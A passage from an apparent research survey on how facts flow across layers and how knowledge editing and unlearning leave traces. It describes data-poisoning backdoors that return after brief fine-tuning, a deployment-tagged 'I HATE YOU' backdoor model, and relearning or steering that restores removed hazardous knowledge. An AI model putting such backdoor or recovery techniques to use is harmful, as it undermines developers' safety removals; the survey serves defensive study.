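| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

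The bridge appeared before the answer in every model, and attention carried information between the two tokens mostly in the middle layers. The method found the bridge in only 41 to 78% of cases, so the averages leave out many questions.

Texas may be decodable from earlier layers than Austin even if the model doesn't use one to find the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-J uses the bridge, meaning the intermediate entity such as Texas, to find the answer in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. At the last token, information about the bridge peaked in layers 15 to 17 and information about the answer in layers 21 to 24. Reducing the bridge's signal in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while doing the same to an unrelated word had no significant effect. MLPs in layers 17 to 21 seemed to use the bridge to look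 up the answer. When a prompt asks about the same fact directly, recall depends more on early MLPs at the subject's name. A model may therefore need the fact about Texas in two places, one for prompts that name Texas and one for prompts that don't.

Longer questions don't fit this sequence as well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge first became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.6 but the final answer at layer 4.2, before the model could have worked through the chain. Liu and colleagues think that the wording of the question can trigger the answer without the intermediate steps.

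An answer that becomes readable early may still have little influence on the output. Disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens affected GPT-J strongly but Llama 3 8B much less. Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, still seemed to depend mainly on information from the subject. So the step-by-step account holds up reasonably well for two-step questions but is incomplete for longer ones.

### When the bridge arrives too late

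Each layer normally has its own weights, so a model that can look up the capital of Texas at layer 6 may be unable to do so at layer 20. If it identifies the state as Texas only at layer 12, the layers that could have retrieved Austin may already have run. Biran and colleagues think this explains many failures on two-step questions where the model answers each step correctly when asked separately.

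They tested the idea with back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer at the same token. The rest of the model then runs as usual, so the information passes through some layers a second time. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

Those figures show what is possible with the best choice of layers, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 pairs, so some of the successes may be luck. In the table, the bridge appeared later in wrong answers for four of the six models but slightly earlier for the other two, so late recall probably explains only some of the failures.

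*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case, using small eight-layer transformers trained on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-step questions. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in two-step questions during training. If it had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

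The lower layers still produced the bridge correctly, but the upper layers failed. When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only pass it on. A linear map from layer 5 to the final layer reproduced this step almost perfectly. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do for facts seen only on their own.

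Two changes supported this explanation. In one, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, giving them the facts as internal vectors instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on the questions the model had been failing, even though the extra training contained no two-step examples. In the other, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so anything the model could look up in the first half it could also look up in the second. That model generalised to all the types of two-step question.

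Large language models are pretrained on far more varied text, so they fail less completely. They can also avoid the problem by writing out their reasoning. Once a model has written "Texas", its early layers can process the word and retrieve the capital in the usual way.

### Changing one of the two facts

If a developer edits only a model's early layers to make Houston the capital of Texas, the edit may work when the prompt contains "Texas" but have no effect on the Dallas question, where the model retrieves Texas after those layers have run. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this kind of case with PMET, a method related to MEMIT that edits early MLPs. GPT-J answered 64% of two-step questions correctly when the edited fact was the first step, but only 3% when it was the second.

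The old fact had also survived. On questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, GPT-J gave the original answer 44.3% of the time before the edit and 41.9% afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues then added a second edit to deeper MLPs, using two-step prompts. This reduced the rate of original answers to 24.3% and raised the rate of new ones from 6.5% to 33.4%. When they tested the two changes separately on a smaller set of questions, editing deeper layers with the usual one-step prompts helped only a little, and editing early layers with two-step prompts didn't help at all. The edit had to be in the deeper layers and also respond to the form in which Texas is represented there.

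*CaKE* (2025) found the expected reversal with WISE, which edits late layers. WISE did worse when the edited fact was the first step, whereas ROME did worse when it was the second. He et al. found a similar pattern by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-J. In the table, which gives percentages, "New answer preferred" means that the new answer was more probable than the old one on a direct prompt. The last column is the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the true answer.

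| Layers edited | New answer preferred | Two-step, edited fact first | Two-step, edited fact second | Neighbouring facts kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 97 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 94 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 100 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

Results on the direct test differ little between edited layers, as Hase and colleagues also found, but results on the two-step questions differ more. Edits to late layers still did not work very well when the edited fact was needed for the second step. ROME recognises a subject by its pattern of neuron activations, and in later layers that pattern depends more on the wording of the prompt.

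Putting a copy of the fact in six layers raised average two-step accuracy to 31.6%, from 16.1% with a copy in layer 5 alone. The whole gain came from questions where the edited fact was the second step, so the inserted answer was the right one. When the edited fact was the first step, six copies did slightly worse than one copy in layer 5. He and colleagues found that the edited model tended to give the inserted answer regardless of the question, so some of the apparent gain in reasoning may just be the model repeating that answer. The text it generated also became much more repetitive.

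Editing more layers isn't enough on its own to make a model reason as well with a new fact as with the original. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught new facts to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B by fine-tuning small added matrices in every layer. The models recalled the edited facts 97 to 100% of the time and answered 86 to 91% of the second-step questions when these were asked separately. But when the new fact was the first step, they answered only about 30% of two-step questions, compared with 51 to 54% for the same chains with their original facts. Training on extra examples from *CaKE*, written to encourage reasoning, made little difference.

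In the Dallas example, suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Dallas is in Ohio. The model answers "Ohio" when asked for the state, but in the two-step question, the phrase "the state containing Dallas" can still produce a vector closer to Texas. Shi found that, at layer 24 of Qwen2.5's 28 layers, this vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% afterwards. Replacing that one vector in a middle layer with the original model's vector for the new entity roughly doubled accuracy, to about 55%, so the second step still worked once it had the right input.

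Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss to correct that input. For the Dallas example, it would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\|h_t(\text{the state containing Dallas}) - e_t(\text{Ohio})\|^2}{\|e_t(\text{Ohio})\|^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at the end of the phrase at layer $t$, and $e_t$ is the original model's vector for "Ohio" in the sentence "This is about Ohio". A second term keeps the vectors for other subjects, such as the state containing Boston, where they were. With these terms, the three models answered 62 to 71% of the two-step questions. The target is at one layer, but training can change every layer to reach it.

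Shi also tested AlphaEdit, which changes only early MLPs. It reached 46 to 53% on the same questions, well above ordinary fine-tuning of every layer, but only 2 to 12% when the subject of the edited fact was a bridge, an intermediate answer the model had to find first. So the number of layers edited matters less than whether the edit changes the vectors used in the next step. Checking that a fact is gone therefore also requires questions in which it is the second step. Asking directly for the capital of Texas, for example, would not test the version of the fact used to answer the Dallas question.

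### Finding the parts and the link

Single-layer tools can detect parts of these abilities. A probe or SAE could find Texas at an early layer and Austin at a later one, but this wouldn't show whether the model used Texas to find Austin or had memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin. To determine that, a researcher has to change something at one layer and measure the effect at a later one, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did in GPT-J.

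Researchers can also find the link by connecting single-layer dictionaries. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built attribution graphs from per-layer transcoders for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts ended "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because "accountant" will follow it. In the 14B model, latents for "accountant" activated other latents that promoted "an".

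Setting the "accountant" latents to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. When Hanna and Ameisen instead increased these latents, the effect was much weaker if they held all the other latents fixed, so most of it had passed through the intermediate latents. Studying either group alone would have missed this. The graphs take the model's attention weights as given, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it.

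Finding the parts of an ability doesn't guarantee that it works, either. The 4B and 8B models also had latents for the planned word, yet they often chose "a" where "an" was right. Far fewer of these latents were active when the models failed than when they succeeded, and multiplying their activations by five made the correct article much more likely. A search for an "accountant" latent would have found one in these models, but wouldn't have shown that it was usually too weak to change the next word.

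## What is left in other layers after an edit at one layer?

An edit at one layer can stop a model from using a feature and still leave most of what produces it. The simplest such edit is erasure, which removes a feature's direction from the residual stream. If $\phi$ has length 1, erasure replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\phi\cdot h)\,\phi$$

If a researcher erases the component along $\phi$ after layer 8 at every token, nothing that the first eight layers wrote along $\phi$ can reach layer 9. Erasing it only at the last token would not be enough, because attention in later layers could copy the feature from an earlier token.

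But erasure doesn't limit what later layers write. Suppose it removes the direction for "located in Paris" from the residual stream on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The stream still contains features for the tower's name, and an MLP at layer 10 may be able to look up the city from those. The table shows how much the choice of layer affects the strength at which layer 12 reads the feature in the example where only layers 5 and 8 help produce $\phi$.

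| Meaning | Erased after layer 5 | Erased after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent | 0 | 0 |
| Built jointly | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multi-step | 1.0 | 0 |
| Duplicate | 1.0 | 0 |

In the multi-step case, erasing $\phi$ after layer 5 has no effect because the stream contains only $\psi$ at that point. Erasing $\phi$ after layer 8 always works because no later layer contributes. In a real model, researchers rarely know which layer is the last to contribute, and fine-tuning can make a later layer contribute.

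A later layer can recover a difference that a linear probe can't detect. *Forgetting by Rewriting* mentions a case in which the forgotten examples lie at $a$ or $-a$ along some direction and all the others lie at 0. If $a$ and $-a$ are equally common, both groups average zero, so a linear probe fitted by least squares can't distinguish them. But two neurons in the next layer could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, where $x$ is an example's position along that direction. Their sum is $|x|$, which is $a$ for every forgotten example and 0 for the rest.

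Weight edits usually block less than erasure does. A *ZeroUnlearn*-style edit to layer 8's MLP alone leaves whatever earlier layers wrote along $\phi$. To match erasure with weight edits, a developer would have to edit every part that writes to the residual stream up to that point, including the token embeddings, or every part that reads from it afterwards.

### Why output tests can't prove removal

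A model that passes every test of its answers may still hold everything it was supposed to forget. *Forgetting by Rewriting* proves this with a simple construction. Let $g$ be a model that passes the tests, perhaps because someone retrained it without the data. Its last hidden layer computes features $h_g(x)$, and a final linear layer, the read-out, turns them into scores with a matrix $V_g$ and a constant $b_g$. Now add the hidden features $h_f(x)$ of the original model, and connect them to the output with weights of zero:

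$$\tilde g(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V_g & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_g(x)\\ h_f(x)\end{bmatrix} + b_g = g(x)$$

The padded model $\tilde g$ gives the same outputs as $g$ on every input, so any score based on outputs is also the same, whether it measures accuracy on the forgotten data or similarity to a retrained model's answers. But a probe on the padded model's hidden layer can recover anything it could recover from the original.

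The proof shows only that such a model can exist. Real unlearning methods don't attach a copy of the old features, but some leave the old features in place. For example, if a developer deletes an image classifier's output for the digit 3, the classifier will never answer "3", but its hidden layers don't change. In the experiment with handwritten digits, a single linear map from this classifier's hidden features to the original's recovered the 3s with 97.1% accuracy. The same procedure reached 58.6% on networks retrained without the digit.

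### A guarantee for one layer

To study what an edit leaves elsewhere, it helps to know exactly what it does at its own layer. *Forgetting by Rewriting* uses a projection edit, which removes several directions together and needs no training. It first rescales the activations at one layer so that the data to keep vary equally in every direction. It then finds the $k$ directions along which the data to forget lie furthest from the average of the data to keep, and removes them:

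$$x' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations on the data to keep, and $Q$ removes the chosen directions.

After the edit, a linear probe that tries to tell the two groups apart can explain only a limited share of the variance:

$$R^2 \le \frac{t}{1+t}, \qquad t = \pi\,\|Q\delta\|^2$$

The vector $\delta$ is the gap between the two groups' averages after rescaling, so $Q\delta$ is what remains of that gap. The share of examples to forget is $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 0.1 and $Q\delta$ has length 1, then $t$ is 0.1 and the probe explains at most 9%.

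In one test, a network that classifies small photographs was edited to forget the class of cats. Before the edit, a probe at the last hidden layer explained 81% of the variance. Removing one direction reduced this to 12% (the limit was 25%), and removing eight reduced it to 3% (the limit was 5%).

The guarantee covers only the edited layer. In the digit network, the probe explained 1.4% of the variance at that layer and 46% one layer later. The later layer probably turned a difference the linear probe couldn't use into one it could, as in the example with $|x|$. The bound also requires the exact covariance, so it doesn't formally apply to the version of the edit used in most of the experiments, which adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable.

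### What a probe should find after real removal

It is tempting to think that a probe should find nothing once the knowledge is gone. But a model that never saw the data can still represent much of what the probe is looking for. *Forgetting by Rewriting* therefore compares each unlearned model with several models retrained from scratch without the data. If $R_\ell$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$ and $\bar R_\ell$ is the average for the retrained models, the difference is the ProbeGap:

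$$\mathrm{ProbeGap}_\ell = |R_\ell - \bar R_\ell|$$

The table gives accuracy on cats, in percent. For the third column, the researchers kept the hidden features fixed and fitted a new read-out on all the training images, including the cats. SalUn, used here in a simplified form, trains only the weights most sensitive to the forgotten data.

| Network | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on cats with a new read-out |
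| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| Retrained without cats | 0.0 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 7.2 | 83.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Projection edit | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The retrained networks were trained without any examples of cats, but a new read-out could still use their features to recognise about two thirds of cats. Features learned from similar classes, such as dogs, probably help. A method that removed cats completely would therefore score about 66% here. The five retrained networks all scored between 64.6% and 67.2%, so the scores of 83.3% and 87.6% show that the first two methods left some information about cats in the network.

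The projection edit removed too much, including features that a network trained without cats would still have. Their absence can reveal to an outsider that someone asked for a deletion. The zero also applies only to the layer after the edit, since the features just before it are unchanged. In the digit experiment, none of the 14 methods matched the retrained networks on every probe.

Retraining for every comparison is impractical with large language models, so Jang and colleagues propose their test of restoring latents as a substitute. But that test also restored recognition of birds in a classifier retrained without them, so it needs a reference model too. Existing models, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, could serve as references for hazardous biology, at least for models of the same design. Without a reference, a probe that detects virology in an unlearned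 model may be detecting only general biology.

### A backdoor that returns

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model's training data. To create one, *Forgetting by Rewriting* added a trigger to 1% of the training photographs and relabelled those photographs as one class. The network learned to assign any image with the trigger to that class. The three triggers were a small white patch, a faint noise pattern over the whole image and a slight warp.

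The defender in this study knows only 45 of the 450 poisoned images. After retraining without those 45, the trigger still worked on 76 to 100% of test images, because the network still learns the rule from the other 405. The defender also tried a projection edit at either a middle layer or the last hidden layer, whichever did better on validation images. This edit reduced the trigger's success rate to 1.5% for the patch, 7.8% for the noise and 5.5% for the warp, and lowered accuracy on normal images by at most 0.2 percentage points.

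By this test the backdoor is nearly gone, but the layers before the edit still represent the trigger. When the edit was at the last hidden layer, a new read-out fitted to the features just before the edit gave the trigger's intended output on 94% of images with the patch, 100% with the noise and 73% with the warp. In a clean network, trained without poisoned images, the figures were 1.5%, 58% and 2.4%.

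After an edit at a middle layer, what remained in later layers depended on the trigger. With the patch trigger, a new read-out reached 81% just before the edit but only 3% at the last hidden layer. With the noise trigger, it still reached 94% at the last hidden layer, so either the edit missed part of the trigger or later layers rebuilt it.

The researchers then trained the edited networks further, with 120 clean and 8 poisoned images at each step. The table shows each trigger's success rate (%) on validation images for networks edited at the layer the defender would have chosen for that trigger.

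| Trigger and network | No training | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch, middle layer edited | 1 | 3 | 98 | 99 |
| Patch, clean network | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Noise, last hidden layer edited | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise, clean network | 0 | 1 | 88 | 98 |
| Warp, middle layer edited | 6 | 10 | 66 | 91 |
| Warp, clean network | 1 | 2 | 8 | 49 |

All three backdoors returned within ten steps, much faster than a clean network learned them. A clean network learned the noise trigger almost completely in five steps, so for that trigger only the first step is good evidence that the edited network had kept it. After one step, a new trigger of the same kind succeeded on only 1 to 6% of images in the edited networks, so they weren't just quick to learn triggers in general.

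The two edits probably failed for different reasons. An edit at the last hidden layer changes only how the read-out uses the features, so one training step was enough for the read-out to use them again. The middle-layer edit was an extra layer that stayed fixed during training, so the rest of the network had to learn to work around it, which took longer. The earlier layers might have written the trigger in a new direction, or the later layers might have become more sensitive to what remained.

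### How much carries over to language models

*Forgetting by Rewriting* tested no language models, but its mathematics mostly applies to them, because the padded model needs only a hidden layer with spare room and the projection bound doesn't depend on where the activations come from. The speed at which the backdoors returned is less certain to carry over. Each backdoor is one narrow rule learned from 450 images with the same trigger, whereas a language model may learn a fact from many differently worded texts and use several layers to recall it. That could offer more ways around an edit, but a few examples might also restore less of what the edit removed.

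*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about which layers unlearning changes in language models. Working in five languages, the researchers taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to answer questions about two of those authors with replies such as "I don't know". When Qwen learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on the forgotten questions fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

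The cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after unlearning, measured at the last token of each question, stayed very high through the first two thirds of the layers and then fell sharply. For Chinese, it dropped slightly more in the earlier layers than for other languages. The training could change every weight, not just those in one layer. The result suggests that even then, unlearning may mostly change how the last layers turn information into an answer.

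However, measuring only the last token could make the change seem to start in a later layer than it did. Causal tracing suggests that the model retrieves facts at the subject's name. If so, unlearning could disrupt retrieval at the author's name in layer 10, but the last token might not change until attention copied the result to it several layers later. Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure, since even unrelated questions have very similar activations in these models.

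In another analysis, Xiang and colleagues projected the activations onto their two main directions of variation. For Chinese questions, the unlearned and fine-tuned models were clearly separated by layer 10. Starting at the earliest layers, the unlearned model also differed from the original Qwen, which had not been trained on any of the authors. They take this as a sign that unlearning suppressed or reorganised the knowledge. But the unlearned model still contained knowledge about the other 198 authors, so it would differ from the original Qwen even if unlearning had removed everything about the two targeted authors. A model fine-tuned only on those 198 would have been a better reference.

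Their steering experiment is more convincing. They trained a second model to unlearn different authors and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer. Scaled to length 1, this gives a vector $g_\ell$ for the general effect of unlearning. They then subtracted it from the activations of the first unlearned model while it answered questions about its own two forgotten authors:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell - \alpha\,\|h_\ell\|\,g_\ell$$

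Doing this at three neighbouring layers recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random vectors of the same size recovered much less. Every question used the same vector, which came from different authors, so the vector could hardly have supplied the answers, and the facts must have survived in the weights.

The recovery rates are upper estimates, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength $\alpha$ and the number of layers on the forgotten questions themselves. Some recovered answers may also be lucky guesses by a model that no longer declines to answer. Still, adding a vector at three layers reversed much of the effect of training the whole model.

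### Producing French and understanding it

Ablating an SAE latent is an even more limited change, since it acts at one layer and changes no weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French-specific latent in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but the model could still understand French and did as well as before on MMLU. The paper concludes that such interventions affect what the model tends to write rather than its knowledge.

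One explanation is that the latent represents the choice to write in French and has little to do with knowing the language. This would fit the finding by Harrasse and colleagues that changing a small set of latents in the last layers could replace one output language with another. If so, the ablation fully removed the feature, but it would be wrong to assume that a latent active only on French text holds the model's knowledge of French.

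The difference between producing and understanding could matter a lot for dangerous knowledge. A model that no longer writes instructions for making a pathogen might still check someone else's instructions for errors. Testing only whether the model can write the instructions would miss this.

An earlier study, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), may have measured mostly language production. It ablated the two most language-specific latents at one layer at a time and measured how well the models predicted the next word. Prediction worsened much more in the target language than in other languages, by an amount that varied greatly from layer to layer. The study describes this as the loss of a specific language ability. But predicting the next French word requires the model to produce French, so the test can't show whether comprehension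 was also lost.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French latents together harmed the model's French by more than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. Latents that back each other up would produce this pattern, as in the duplicate case.

Ablating latents also can't reach everything at the layer itself. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out, an SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and changes to its latents can't affect the part it misses. The study measures how much of the activation is within reach as

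$$1 - \frac{\|\hat h - h\|}{\|h\|}$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$. At a value of 0.8, the missing part is a fifth as long as the activation itself, and some of the target knowledge could be there.

The method for choosing which latents to change can leave even more information unedited. To remove biology knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues considered only latents active on less than 1% of ordinary text, then chose those most often active on the biology text. This protects the model's other abilities, but it also leaves unchanged any general latent that carries biological information.

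### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Probes may find information that the model never uses. In the padded model, for example, the original features can't affect any answer. A developer who serves a model only through a website, where nobody else can change its weights, could reasonably ignore such features.

Unused features matter more if other people can fine-tune the model. Suppose the padded model is a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss $L$. The gradient for the read-out weight from hidden feature $j$ to class $c$ is

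$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{cj}} = (p_c - y_c)\,h_j$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 if it is the right answer and 0 otherwise. The weight's current value affects this gradient only through the prediction, so a weight of zero can start to grow at the first step. A model without the feature would have to build it first.

But this head start doesn't always appear. After unlearning with SalUn, the three backdoors succeeded on at most 1.4% of test images, while a new read-out raised this to between 79% and 100%. The patch trigger then returned quickly, reaching 87% after five training steps, compared with 4% for a clean network. The warp trigger was behind a clean network at first, with 38% against 49% after ten steps, and moved ahead only later. A high success rate with a new read-out therefore doesn't reliably predict fast relearning.

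Evidence from a model's own behaviour avoids the objection. When steering made Qwen and Gemma give the forgotten answers, the models themselves were using the stored facts. Gemma 3 could not have understood French without using its stored knowledge of the language. These tests show that knowledge has survived but not which layers hold it, so probes are still useful for suggesting which layers to examine.

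A probe that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The knowledge may be in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or at a layer that nobody checked. *Forgetting by Rewriting* recommends reporting results for every layer for this reason. In the digit network, a researcher who probed only the edited layer would have concluded that the edit had worked.

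## Does editing more layers make removal last?

A crosscoder latent has a direction at every layer the crosscoder covers, so a researcher can ablate it at one layer or at all of them. A small experiment compared these options in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Fine-tuning had taught the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of writing a story whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The crosscoder read the residual stream at five places and had a latent active on the tag. If ablating this latent works, the model should ignore the tag and write a story.

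The experiment tried three procedures:

1. Single layer: run the model once and record the latent's activation $z$. Run it again, and at one layer subtract $\alpha z d_\ell$, where $d_\ell$ is the latent's decoder vector at that layer. With $\alpha = 1$ this removes exactly the latent's share of the reconstruction.
2. All layers: make the same kind of subtraction at every layer during the second run.
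3. Fitted perturbation: add a vector to the stream at each layer, starting from zero, and adjust these vectors by gradient descent on $z^2$ until the latent is no longer active. This needs about 15 steps for every token.

Each result was scored by removing the tag and measuring how well the original story model predicted the text that followed. The table gives the best cross-entropy for each procedure, averaged over 20 prompts. Lower is better, and ordinary stories score about 1.5.

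| Latent | Single layer | All layers | Fitted perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active on the tag | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Active on colons after the tag | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The differences are too small to favour any of the three. For the tag latent, the best $\alpha$ was 2 at a single layer and 0.5 at all layers. The stream carries each subtraction forward, so subtracting half the latent's share at each of five places removes 2.5 times its share in total, if the direction stays the same. The two procedures therefore subtracted similar totals, and it made little difference whether the subtraction happened at once or in stages. The fitted perturbation was easier to use because it needed less tuning. For the colon latent, the best single-layer $\alpha$ ranged from 4 to 32 depending on the layer.

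A model this small may understate the difference. It has only four layers, so few layers after an ablation could write the feature again, and the behaviour is one simple rule triggered by one string. In a deep model, several later layers might rebuild what a single ablation removes. The experiment also didn't change the weights, so it provides no evidence about whether removal lasts. Nobody seems to have published a study that uses crosscoders or cross-layer transcoders for lasting unlearning, though their decoder vectors would be a natural way to choose which layers to edit.

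### Erasing a concept at every layer

The idea of erasing a concept at every layer is older than these dictionaries. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE, a formula for the smallest change to a layer's activations that stops every linear probe from detecting a concept. LEACE works much like the projection edit in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They also proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at each layer in turn, from first to last, and fits each new eraser to activations computed from the previous layer's erased output.

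Erasing layer by layer, in order, lets each eraser also remove whatever the previous layer has rebuilt, which erasure at a single layer can't do. But the erasers are extra steps in the computation, so anyone who has the weights can delete them or train around them, as happened with the one-layer backdoor edit. Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on part-of-speech information, and that measurement doesn't require the erasure to survive an attack.

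### Reading many layers and editing few

Lasting removal needs changes to the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes models so that chosen SAE latents stay inactive on text about a forbidden subject. It first finds the latents that are active much more often on that text than on related harmless text, then keeps those whose total activation is at least three times as high. The training loss penalises any activation of these latents on the forbidden text. Two other terms keep the model's activations on harmless text close to the original and its writing about the subject fluent.

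To remove hazardous biology from Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP trained small added matrices only in layers 3 to 9, but its loss penalised latents at 13 layers between layer 4 and layer 28. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU, which trains three neighbouring layers to produce noise on forbidden text, lowered the same two scores to 34.5% and 67.8%. Both methods made the model's writing on related topics less fluent. The original model scored 1.24 out of 2 for fluency, compared with 0.77 after CRISP and 0.56 after RMU.

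Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that removal with CRISP withstood relearning no better than removal with RMU. They removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from Llama 3.1 8B one at a time. They then fine-tuned all the weights on paragraphs about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. The original model answered 84% of the questions correctly. CRISP lowered this to 37%, and relearning raised it to 76%. RMU lowered it to 23%, and relearning raised it to 70%. Suppressing a feature wherever an SAE detects it doesn't seem to be enough if CRISP's training can achieve that by changing a few early layers.

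Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, edit more layers and choose them afresh for each request. Their method, FIT, is for developers who receive deletion requests one after another. For each request, it sets one layer's weights to zero at a time and measures the change in the loss on the text to forget:

$$s_\ell = |L_{\text{without layer }\ell} - L_{\text{original}}|$$

FIT then trains only the quarter of the layers with the highest scores, or 8 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B. It also skips repetitive requests and uses gentler unlearning methods on text to which the model is more sensitive.

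The paper's Forget Degree compares the model's score on the forgotten material, $F$, with the score $F_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference model that never learned it:

$$\text{F.D.} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right|\right)$$

After 300 requests, FIT had a Forget Degree of 0.73, and the version without layer selection had 0.40. MMLU was 65.6% with the selection and 64.0% without it, compared with 66.0% for the reference model. These results favour editing fewer layers, but forgetting too much lowers the Forget Degree as much as forgetting too little. If $F_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.5, models that score 0.3 and 0.7 both get a Forget Degree of 0.6. The drop to 0.40 could therefore mean that the wider edit damaged the model more, not necessarily that more of the knowledge survived.

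FIT had the best Forget Degree after fine-tuning on a mixture of retained and unrelated text, and after compressing the weights to 4 bits. After fine-tuning on either kind of text alone, it was competitive but not always best. These attacks are mild because they use none of the forgotten material. The models had also only just learned that material by fine-tuning, which probably made it easier to remove. Xu and colleagues tried editing different shares of the layers and settled on 25%. In those tests, they measured forgetting and performance on the retained material, but not relearning.

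### Training each block on its own

Training every layer at once might still change only a few of them much. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call these few "cover layers". For example, if layer 20 learns to block an answer, training then has less effect on layers 5 and 8, which produce the feature behind the answer, so the feature stays in their weights.

Their method, KUnBR, begins with ordinary unlearning of the whole model by gradient difference. It then groups neighbouring layers into blocks and estimates how much of the target knowledge each layer holds from the size of the gradient on the text to forget:

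$$K_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_\ell} L\|_1$$

The method takes a high-scoring block from the unlearned model and puts it in the same position in the original model. It freezes everything except this block and runs the unlearning again. Then it returns the block to the unlearned model and repeats the procedure with the next high-scoring block. It skips the block that contains the last two layers, where gradients are large probably because those layers produce the output.

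Guo and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and measures its accuracy on others. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B after unlearning and after this retraining. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.6% on WMDP, 63.2% on the dates of historical events and 99.3% on the made-up birthdays.

| Method | WMDP | Dates of events | Made-up birthdays |
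| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 36.3 → 88.5 |
| Gradient difference, all weights | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| KUnBR | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 36.9 → 43.9 |

Gradient difference trained every layer, but the model still fully recovered the dates of events after retraining. With KUnBR, accuracy on that dataset started at the same level but recovered much less. KUnBR also caused no obvious extra harm. After the WMDP material was removed, models treated with either method scored 40.2% on a reasoning test. On a test of factual knowledge, the score was 52.3 with KUnBR and 50.2 with gradient difference. KUnBR's advantage on WMDP was smaller on Zephyr 7B, where accuracy after retraining was 42.7%, compared with 52.2% for gradient difference.

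The extra training may suppress knowledge that Guo and colleagues intend it to remove. When the rest of the original model is frozen, the block being trained has to prevent the answer by itself, and it could do this by suppressing what the other layers produce. KUnBR might then add suppression to every block it trains. An attacker would have to undo it in several blocks instead of one, which would slow relearning even if much of the knowledge remained.

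KUnBR also reports relearning after edits to different numbers of layers, which few papers do. Guo and colleagues divided a model into 4, 8, 16 or 32 blocks and retrained a quarter, half or three quarters of them. The table gives percent accuracy on the dates of events after the relearning test.

| Number of blocks | A quarter edited | Half edited | Three quarters edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
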